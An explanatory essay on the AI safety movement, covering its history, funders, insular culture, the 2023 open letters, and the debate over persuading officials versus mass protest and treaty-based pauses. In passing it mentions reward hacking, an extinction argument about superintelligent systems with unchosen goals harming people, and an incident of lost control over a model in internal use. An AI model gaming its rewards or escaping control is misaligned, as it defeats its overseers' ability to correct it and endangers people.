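# Whether a divided AI safety movement can shape policy, and how concern about distant AI risks competes with present benefits

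## What the AI safety movement is

The AI safety movement is a loose set of researchers, campaigners, funders and policy groups who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and want governments to act before it does. The worst risks they worry about are existential, meaning they could lead to human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They focus mostly on frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, and its successors.

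The AI safety movement has no formal membership. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares belonging to it to being a progressive or a conservative, because membership rests on shared worries. These worries have to be more detailed and more dire than the vague unease that many Americans feel about AI. A simpler definition would include every research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that definition appealing but argue that it fits badly with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk. For instance, it would count a study of racial bias in sentencing software as AI safety research, but such work is usually called AI ethics. AI ethics covers research and advocacy on harms AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance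 and exploitation of workers. It has its own conferences and institutes, and many of its leading figures sharply criticise the safety movement.

### From a mailing list to a funded field

The AI safety movement began among people who wanted powerful AI as soon as possible. *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen's primer for journalists, starts its history around 1995 with the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list. Its members included Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 1998 Yudkowsky was still arguing for the fastest possible route to the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, and called reaching it "the Interim Meaning of Life". By 2001 he was trying to work out how anyone could build a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer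 that satisfied him.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research, the attempt to make AI act according to human values, to Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded around 2000. In 2003, Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of what could go wrong, a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. Until recently, most academics considered the subject fringe.

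Two communities kept the movement going through those years. LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, taught its readers to reason carefully and took human-level AI seriously long before most universities did. Effective altruism, a movement to do the most good per unit of money or effort, came out of Oxford philosophy and at first concentrated on extreme poverty. It turned towards AI because of the argument that if future people matter morally, and there could be a great many of them, extinction destroys far more than the lives of those who die in it. Even a modest cut in its probability would then be worth a lot. By 2019, according to Justen, leading effective altruists ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the century.

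Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 but was later won over. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official focus, and it has since given more than $530 million to the cause, most of it from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer estimates that the organization, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on AI since January 2024 alone.

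Respectability arrived over the same period. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 as the landmark. A second meeting, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. Between the two came a technical agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophical fears into five engineering problems:

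- side effects that the designer did not want;
- reward hacking, where a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its designers keep score;
- oversight of systems whose work people cannot fully check;
- safe exploration, so that a system does no damage while it learns;
- robustness in situations unlike those of training.

The leading AI companies grew out of the same circles. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who within weeks made the first major investment in their company, DeepMind. Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly out of fear of what Hassabis might do with the technology, and in 2021 seven senior staff left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these circles and is now among their fiercest critics, argues in an interview with Hendrix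 (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the people raising the alarm are largely responsible for the race. That conclusion is open to doubt, since profit would surely have drawn someone in, but Justen, who is far more sympathetic to these circles, gives much the same history. It helps explain why arguments about the companies are so bitter, since the people arguing are former colleagues.

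### A close-knit community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the fullest outside study of how the movement sustains itself. It treats the movement as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The researchers studied four parts of the movement's work: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

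They illustrate the process with an imagined student. She studies computer science, worries about the ethics of it, and joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*. The group introduces her to online forums, which lead her to a career plan. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in the evenings she reads safety papers on the same forums. No one deceives or pressures her, but her friends, her reading, her job and her sense of what matters all come from one source. When officials start looking for people who understand AI risk, people like her already work in the field.

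Forecasting, prizes and grants also help sustain the movement. Forecasting assigns dates and probabilities to events nobody has yet observed, which gives members common numbers to plan around. Prizes and grants draw in outsiders to work on questions that insiders chose. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her co-authors began their work in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund. Some of the fund's grants paid for computer science professors to take a semester off from teaching, and the professors accepted the money as they would any other grant, without asking what ideas lay behind it.

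FTX then went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Ahmed had asked her colleagues what their study would be worth if the whole community had vanished a year later, but the community grew. Its forums, career advice and friendships outlasted a major funder, although Open Philanthropy's continued funding must have helped.

The danger is uniform thinking, because if nearly everyone starts from the same premises, nobody is well placed to notice a false one. Ahmed told Hendrix that one reason for the study was to learn what beliefs AI hype can lead people to accept "without really much critique" and then build their lives and careers around. She also complained about a lack of candour, saying that she and her colleagues saw forum posts that advised people to play down a project's links to effective altruism.

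There are two reasons for caution about this study. It describes mechanisms that would make people think alike but does not measure whether they do, and it appeared in a journal issue whose co-editor places herself, a little hesitantly, in the AI ethics camp. Still, Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports much the same thing from inside the movement. Its example is METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the AI companies, and other staff came from organisations close to effective altruism. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary academic venues, one of the standard replies was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

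Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment research needs independent verification, with several teams trying to replicate and break each safety claim. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations. The sample is very small, had only one coder and includes no ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison. The result is therefore consistent with a habit of weak checking but doesn't show that insularity causes it.

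Frazier sees the same community differently. He describes members from many countries and disciplines, including people who build AI for a living and would lose from heavy regulation, and he thinks this breadth protects the movement from being dismissed as a clique. But he gets some of that breadth by counting people who raise similar doubts and have never called themselves members. Both descriptions can be true if the movement has a close-knit core and a large, loosely attached outer group, which seems the most likely explanation. The outer group grew a great deal in 2023.

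### The two statements of 2023

ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and its more capable successor, GPT-4, in March 2023. A week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits and legal liability for harm. It has 31,810 signatures.

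The Future of Life Institute had to explain its open letter almost at once. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it, and denied that worry about future systems meant indifference to discrimination, misinformation or lost jobs. No laboratory paused. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short and wrote in *TIME* that "we need to shut it all down".

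The second statement, by contrast, was a single sentence. Released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, as well as Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) notes that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The preamble explained that people found it hard to voice fears about the most severe risks, and that a short text might make it easier.

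The statement probably drew many of its signatories because it asked companies only to agree, whereas the pause letter had asked them to stop training more powerful models. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance, but he signed the statement, which committed him to nothing he was not already saying in public. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at the matter very carefully.

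According to Justen, the burst of attention in 2023 brought in prominent scientists and widened the movement's concerns to include job loss and concentrated power. It also provoked a backlash from AI ethics researchers, who asked why speculative dangers were getting all the attention, and from technologists who wanted AI development to go faster. The Future of Life Institute made another demand in a September 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement lists 134,015 signatures, more than four times the pause letter's total.

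### The movement in 2026

By 2026 the movement had a division of labour. Coefficient Giving is the main funder. METR is one of the technical non-profits, and similar research is done inside a company by Anthropic's safety teams and inside a government by the UK AI Security Institute. Training schemes include the MATS programme, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors; Transformer reports that applications to it have risen about twentyfold in three years. In a discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argues that many new recruits to places such as Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and policy institutes like GovAI would do more good by founding organisations that bring in more people.

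Other groups work mainly to persuade people. The Alliance for Secure AI is an advocacy non-profit whose communications chief told Transformer, for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that AI sceptics' concerns fall into "two big buckets", acute harms and existential threats. ControlAI, a British campaign group, pays popular video makers to reach people who would never look for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. PauseAI and Stop AI hold street protests, and some of the movement's supporters now spend money on elections.

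The movement is broad, and its members do not all agree. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes the wider debate as a range of competing voices rather than a clash between two sides. Within the movement, three disagreements matter most for policy. The first is whether to rely on expert advocacy (research, briefings and negotiation with officials) or on mass campaigning (protests, petitions and public pressure on legislators). The second is whether to support the more cautious AI companies or oppose them all. The third is whether to put future catastrophes or present harms first.

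### Four tests of influence

Whether such a movement can shape policy depends on what counts as shaping it. Four tests, each harder to pass than the last, distinguish the possible meanings.

1. **Being consulted.** Officials ask advocates for evidence or advice. Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI in the US Senate are an example; at one of them, Hendrix recalls, Schumer went round the room asking people for their estimate of the probability of doom.
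2. **Setting the agenda.** Officials take up the problem that advocates describe and treat it as theirs to solve. When a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024, the headlines went to innovation, but Frazier saw the movement's influence in a section on safeguarding against AI risks.
3. **Getting a law passed.** A legislature places a binding duty on someone. Defeating a hostile bill can matter just as much in practice, but it creates no new duty and so falls short of this test.
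4. **Having the law enforced with effect.** A regulator or court applies the duty, and companies behave differently as a result.

*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes the AI safety movement's recent influence on AI governance to giving officials things they can use, above all structured evaluations that express a model's capabilities and risks as numbers. Being useful helps the movement keep its access to officials, but it does not by itself produce a majority in a legislature. Critics quoted in the same paper also doubt that the numbers capture the risks that matter.

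Every level also raises the question of whether advocates caused the change, since governments might have acted anyway, after a scandal or under pressure from someone else. Nine days after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute was already pointing to results: another organisation had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to press its member states on AI ethics. The request to the commission came in the same week as the letter, but that timing is weak evidence that the letter prompted it. UNESCO's use of the letter is better evidence because it links the advocates' work to what an official body then did, though it goes no further than the second test.

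## The case for persuading officials rather than building a mass movement

Expert advocacy had its best year in 2023. Rishi Sunak met leading safety advocates several times, and his government then founded what is now the UK AI Security Institute and hosted the first international AI safety summit. The policy analyst Anton Leicht explains in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (February 2025) that this worked because officials knew they did not understand AI and wanted help, which few people could give. Some safety advocates could, and they passed on their worries as they explained the technology.

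Seven months later, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argued against turning to the public instead. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and PauseAI was gaining support. Leicht thought AI safety already had real but quiet public support and a high reputation among experts, and that an organised mass movement would endanger both. He objects to funders and policy groups setting out to create a movement, not to citizens taking up the cause by themselves.

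### Demands that keep changing

Leicht argues that people join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge it by whether it wins that demand. If the leaders change the demand, some followers feel betrayed and the movement splits. Brexit worked well as a cause because one demand united people who disliked the European Union for many different reasons. AI safety is a poor fit for a mass movement because the useful demand keeps changing.

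Leicht's *A Moving Target* (July 2025) shows how quickly AI rules can fall behind the technology. The drafters of the EU's AI Act first aimed at finished AI products. When powerful general-purpose models arrived, the drafters added late rules based on how much computing power went into training a model. Soon afterwards, companies found that they could get better results by letting a model compute for longer while it answered, so training compute became a worse guide to a model's abilities. SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, relied on similar thresholds, which would now be a poor way to identify frontier models.

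These examples are good, but they also count against expert advocacy, because officials and their advisers wrote those rules and a statute is harder to revise than a slogan. Leicht partly concedes this when he says he would have no strong answer if the US government asked him for the ideal AI policy. He instead supports measures that make sense however the technology develops, such as transparency, whistleblower protection and outside testing. He admits that these are politically weak, because it sounds odd to call AI the riskiest thing ever and then ask for a reporting requirement.

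He forecast that a movement would get stuck on outdated demands. So far, campaigners have adapted, dropping the GPT-4 threshold of the 2023 pause letter while keeping the idea of a pause. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 asked the heads of AI companies to commit to pausing if everyone else did. Even Brexit is a doubtful example, since Nigel Farage has built a new party from many of the same voters around different demands.

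Efforts to turn the demand into law have gone worse. In late March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data center construction. Leicht attacked it as one version of a pause in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), and a month later called it "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea" in *Seductive Salience* (2026).

Pause advocates reply that their demand was never tied to a particular kind of model. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, which one of them posted on the forum LessWrong in spring 2026, raises the question of what happens if transparency and audits reveal that a system is too dangerous. Its author reads Leicht as offering only unspecified "surgical policy interventions" at that point. Much of this disagreement is about the size of the risk, as Leicht acknowledges. Someone who thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely can wait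 for a precise rule, whereas someone who thinks it nearly certain will accept a crude one.

### Progress nobody can see

Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so their followers can see that seat belts, car design and speed limits all serve the same end, and the campaign can move from one to the next. Leicht points out that nobody can measure extinction risk this way. A real fall in the risk would be invisible, and some apparent victories could make matters worse. If companies stopped releasing their best models and used them only in-house, the public would see less of the danger without being any safer.

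This is more an observation about the subject than a prediction, and it seems mostly right. There are partial substitutes. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 40 current members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. That count measures the reach of the advocates' message rather than anyone's safety.

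AI accidents more closely resemble the roadside deaths Leicht discusses. Interviewed for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* before the November 2026 midterms, he cited an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case of lost control over a model in internal use. A movement could count such incidents and use the total in its campaign, but the total might fall only because companies had become better at keeping incidents quiet.

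### Capture by more popular causes

Few people will join a movement because of a complicated argument about losing control of AI, so organisers have to draw on fear for jobs, environmental worries and dislike of technology companies. Leicht expects these causes to take over, since they have larger followings and simpler demands. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that meet a general demand for AI regulation but do little about catastrophe.

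The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is the best test so far, and both sides can cite it. Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders in February 2026, the month before the bill appeared. Leicht admits that this "sounds a lot like success", but he thinks that wing of the Democratic party would have turned against AI anyway, as another case of unchecked corporate power, so its demands will follow its own politics. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* reports that he predicted a popular version of a pause would leave out what the safety movement wants, such as export controls. But a commenter there quoted Sanders's summary of the bill, which would ban the export of advanced AI chips to countries without laws against, among other things, existential risks from AI. The safety movement's concerns therefore did get into the text. Leicht gives the bill almost no chance of passing, though, and it is harder to say whether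 those concerns would survive bargaining over a bill that had a real chance.

He expects a broad coalition for a pause to break up over what to pause. He told ChinaTalk that people who fear for their jobs want AI kept out of workplaces. They might not object if companies kept building stronger models for internal use, which is what worries the safety movement.

Campaigners answer that staying out would be worse. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. The same article cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Campaigners on that risk may therefore need allies to get it onto the agenda at all. In his answer to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, Leicht agreed that an anti-AI movement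 will happen either way, and objected only to attaching existential risk to it. That is a large concession, because in 2025 he was arguing about whether to start a movement, and the question now is whether to join one.

Mobilising people may also be harder than either side assumes. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a multi-country study, tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI. The messages changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less willing to take political action and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. The study concerned jobs and automation, so its results may not apply to warnings of catastrophe.

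### Borrowed credibility

Leicht argues that 99 senators voted in July 2025 to strike down a federal moratorium on state AI laws because the opposition looked spontaneous. Its best-known figures were the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. A politician who hears from 5,000 activists cares less about their votes than about the wider public mood they may represent. If a funder assembled those activists, they are weaker evidence of that mood, and opponents who find out can use the funding to dismiss unprompted support as well. He thinks the campaign against the moratorium avoided this problem only because PauseAI's role was tiny compared with Bannon's.

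Opponents have made the accusation, as he predicted. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed efforts to communicate about AI risk as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money". There is little sign that the accusation has worked. Another attempt at a moratorium failed in Congress late in 2025, after the movement-building had begun. Election money can also matter without looking spontaneous. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 political committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of election money, while their main opponent reported no new donations for the quarter.

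Leicht's other worry about credibility is guilt by association. He accepts that noisy activists can help moderates when outsiders see the two as clearly separate, but he thinks the safety organisations' shared funders rule this out. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (February 2025), he gives the example of SB 1047, a bill that some organisations gambled on. When that backfired, most of the others suffered too.

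The embarrassments he expected did happen. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and, Transformer reports, had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the language.

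However, none of this seems to have shut the moderates out. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had become closely involved in AI policy because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them. Their alarm may have outweighed the damage to the moderates.

### Narrow groups instead

Leicht wants many small organisations instead of one broad movement, with each speaking for a real constituency on an issue it already cares about. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by backing legislation on child sexual abuse material. He suggests similar groups for workers and for artists concerned about copyright. Such a group is hard to capture because it already has its own cause, and organisations that work on catastrophic risk are less likely to be blamed for its mistakes.

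He had outlined a broader version in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, with separate conservative and left-wing safety groups, research institutes that do no lobbying, and open disagreement among all of them. That version also allowed provocative public campaigns, provided that different people ran them. This is hard to reconcile with his later advice that funders should dissociate themselves from movement-building, unless he had since decided that the separation could not be made convincing.

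Leicht's own objection about manufactured support also applies to the alternative. If a safety funder sets up an artists' group, opponents can trace that funding too. Leicht says the differences have to be genuine, but a genuinely independent group will pursue its own priorities. In Encode's case, a law on abuse material can protect children and win allies, but it does very little about the risk of losing control of an advanced model, and that risk has no obvious constituency to represent.

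### Access without leverage

Leicht trusts experts, but before he attacked movement-building, he admitted in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that by early 2025 the safety coalition could inform politicians but not make them act. Voters told pollsters they favoured safety rules but did not rank AI among the issues that mattered most to them. Republicans associated AI safety closely enough with Democrats to retaliate against it, while Democrats did not bother to campaign on it. Bills can also pass with support from both parties when few people are watching, but that works best for cheap measures, and safety rules looked expensive. Renaming the field "AI security" would fool nobody unless the proposals changed as well.

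The campaigners' best argument comes from their main critic, who traces part of the problem to an early decision to build an elite movement with little to say to the general public.

Some safety researchers had noticed the problem earlier. Between March 2023 and February 2024 Euan McLean of FAR AI, a safety research organisation, interviewed 17 experts in the field. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports what they considered the movement's mistakes:

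- Nine complained of too much abstract theory and too little evidence.
- Eight called the movement too insular.
- Six criticised its messaging, four of them because some voices were too extreme or strange.
- Three said it had underrated public opinion and government policy as routes to safety.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, condemned the hope of fixing things through "elite shady back-room deals". Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the pursuit of money and influence had made outsiders distrust the movement, and he wanted it to inform the public openly. But three of the 17 respondents called campaigning for a pause a mistake, and only one spoke in favour of it. McLean warns that the sample was not representative and included nobody from Yudkowsky's institute, which several respondents criticised. The topics also varied between interviews, so each count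 is a minimum. The interviews do establish that dislike of insularity was common among insiders by early 2024, including some who did not favour protest.

Officials began to act in 2026. Leicht told ChinaTalk that banks, alarmed by what Mythos could do to their software, went to the Treasury, and an executive order followed. Neither briefings nor marches seem to have been the main cause. He thinks the resulting policy focuses too much on hacking, partly because the government had built so little expertise beforehand. Expert advocates could reasonably say that this is why someone has to prepare good proposals before a crisis. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, likewise argues that advocates can keep safety on the agenda while governments have other priorities.

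In the same interview, Leicht doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, because he expected few warnings that were frightening without being disastrous. Then, on 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. The surge counts somewhat against Leicht's view, but it began with insiders, and Hiscott and Hendrycks were writing in an advocacy group's newsletter six days after the resignation.

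Leicht's view of public attention had already shifted by then. He now thinks it works well for blocking bad laws, where a coalition need only agree on what it dislikes, and badly for writing good ones. He calls it rational for advocates to stir up the public if companies refuse every compromise. Where compromise is possible, he would keep public attention off frontier safety for a while, though he admits that the democratic objection to this troubles him deeply. He answers that elected officials should have a chance to produce a policy first, which voters can then judge. In January 2026, he had told advocates in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) to prepare for the period right after the midterms, so the officials' chance has only just begun.

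## The case for mass public pressure

Advocates of mass campaigning think the movement has relied on quiet persuasion for long enough. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists policies that insiders helped to win in 2023 and 2024, including a transparency regime in President Biden's executive order on AI and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. Donald Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU prepared to weaken and delay its act. Few voters had asked for either set of rules, which probably made both easy to undo.

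Companies also get far more time with ministers. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies in British government disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is not quite fair because ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers, but in the technology department industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. In the US, Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

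Safety advocates cannot match the industry's money or access to politicians. But politicians also need votes, and supporters of mass campaigning argue that only a large number of worried voters could outweigh the industry.

### What the three main groups do

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023. The group holds legal protests, and before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 its supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty to stop companies training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes anyone who supports that solution, whatever worries them about AI.

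ControlAI starts with legislators. Its staff brief them individually about extinction risk and ask each for a public commitment, while its website helps ordinary people write to their representatives. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its head, Miotti (2026), calls on governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. ControlAI asks British politicians to sign a milder statement, which warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security but calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* describes a stronger Canadian statement, which calls on Canada to negotiate an international prohibition.

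The Machine Intelligence Research Institute provides the starkest warning, in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the most detailed plan, in a paper by four of its staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty and responds to anticipated objections.

### How a pause or ban would work

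Some of these ideas have reached a legislature. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The details come from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. The bill and the two treaty proposals differ a good deal:

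| Proposal | Who would enforce it | What it would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's treaty | A new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency | Training of general models larger or more capable than GPT-4, or with more than 10²⁵ operations | When developers can guarantee safety under democratic control, which may be never |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | A coalition led by the US and China, each free to run its own checks | Training with more than 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | When alignment research has years of proven success, perhaps after decades |
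| The Sanders and Casar bill | A new US cabinet-level agency | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI development for a time | The pause ends once the regulator is running and has set its rules |

The American pause could be short, since it depends on setting up an agency rather than solving a scientific problem. The permanent ban could apply widely, because the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Scher and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

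Both treaties depend on counting computer chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips from a few suppliers, so inspectors have something physical to look for. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Training runs that use 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, but smaller runs would not. People could keep using existing models. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project by other means.

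The treaty's most controversial part is its limit on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 81 times fewer, or about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the level at which monitoring starts. A few years later, inspectors would have to monitor home computers. The treaty would therefore forbid research into such algorithms, though its drafters say that banning research is normally a bad idea.

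Other supporters of a pause worry about the same problem. *Is a pause enforceable?* introduces a paper that looks for each policy's "breakdown point", the size below which a training run is too small to police. A contributor to *Is pausing AI possible?* thinks a strictly enforced limit on computation would slow progress by a factor of two to four, and that the best policies would delay superhuman AI by a couple of years at most. If that is right, "pause" is a misleading name for the demand. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a gentler design that would let large training runs go ahead under audit and give an international network of AI safety institutes the power to halt them if the risks were unacceptable.

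### Saying it plainly

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction, and they say this is not hyperbole. Their institute's treaty paper outlines the reasoning. An automated process sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can read a goal in those numbers or put one there by hand. Yet the systems are getting better at pursuing goals. A system much more capable than people, with goals nobody chose, could kill people deliberately to prevent competition or as a side effect of something else, and there would be no second attempt.

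For someone who believes that any superintelligence built by current methods would be fatal, softening the warning would be a practical mistake. A minister who hears that AI carries serious risks will turn to reporting rules and safety tests, which would be useless if that belief is correct. Scher and colleagues believe that world leaders would find the political will to stop if they understood the danger. On that view, governments mainly lack information, and a softened warning leaves out what they most need to know.

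The risk is that listeners dismiss the speaker. Several experts McLean interviewed had already complained that some of the movement's voices were too extreme or strange. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It says that the group briefs lawmakers "without mincing words", and that about half of the British politicians it met who were not yet supporters went on to sign its statement. But politicians who agree to such a meeting are probably more open than most, and the statement was much weaker than a call for a ban.

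Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty, because governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for far smaller risks. Campaigners could therefore demand the treaty without claiming that extinction is nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares make that claim in their book because they think it is true.

The superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, gave no probability of disaster and called for a conditional ban that people could support for very different reasons. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Having such varied signatories made it hard to dismiss the demand as a cause of the left or the right, though they had to agree on little to sign it.

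### From campaign to law

Campaigners expect protests, videos and books to make more people take AI seriously. Some of those people will then give the issue weight when they vote, which pollsters call salience. Candidates will promise action to win or keep those votes, and the winners will pass a law. Salience matters most in this account because companies are most likely to get their way on issues that few voters follow, and legislators can weaken a bill nobody has heard of without losing votes.

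The first difficulty is getting people to turn up. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said that her group's protests are often very small because people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), a profile of a German activist who gave up his doctorate for the cause, carries a headline about why worry over AI drives so few people onto the streets. The turnout in late 2026 was mixed:

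- On 17 September, about two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a technology conference in San Francisco, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.
- On 20 October, the non-profit Irreplaceable organised walkouts in 50 US cities and campuses. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) counted about two dozen people at OpenAI's office.
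- On 21 November, around 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.
- On 5 December, hundreds marched through London with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, and Pull The Plug, a British campaign against technology companies' control of AI.

The rally of 1,000 people was large for a movement whose most prominent action of 2025 was a hunger strike by a handful of activists. But it is still tiny for a movement that hopes to frighten politicians.

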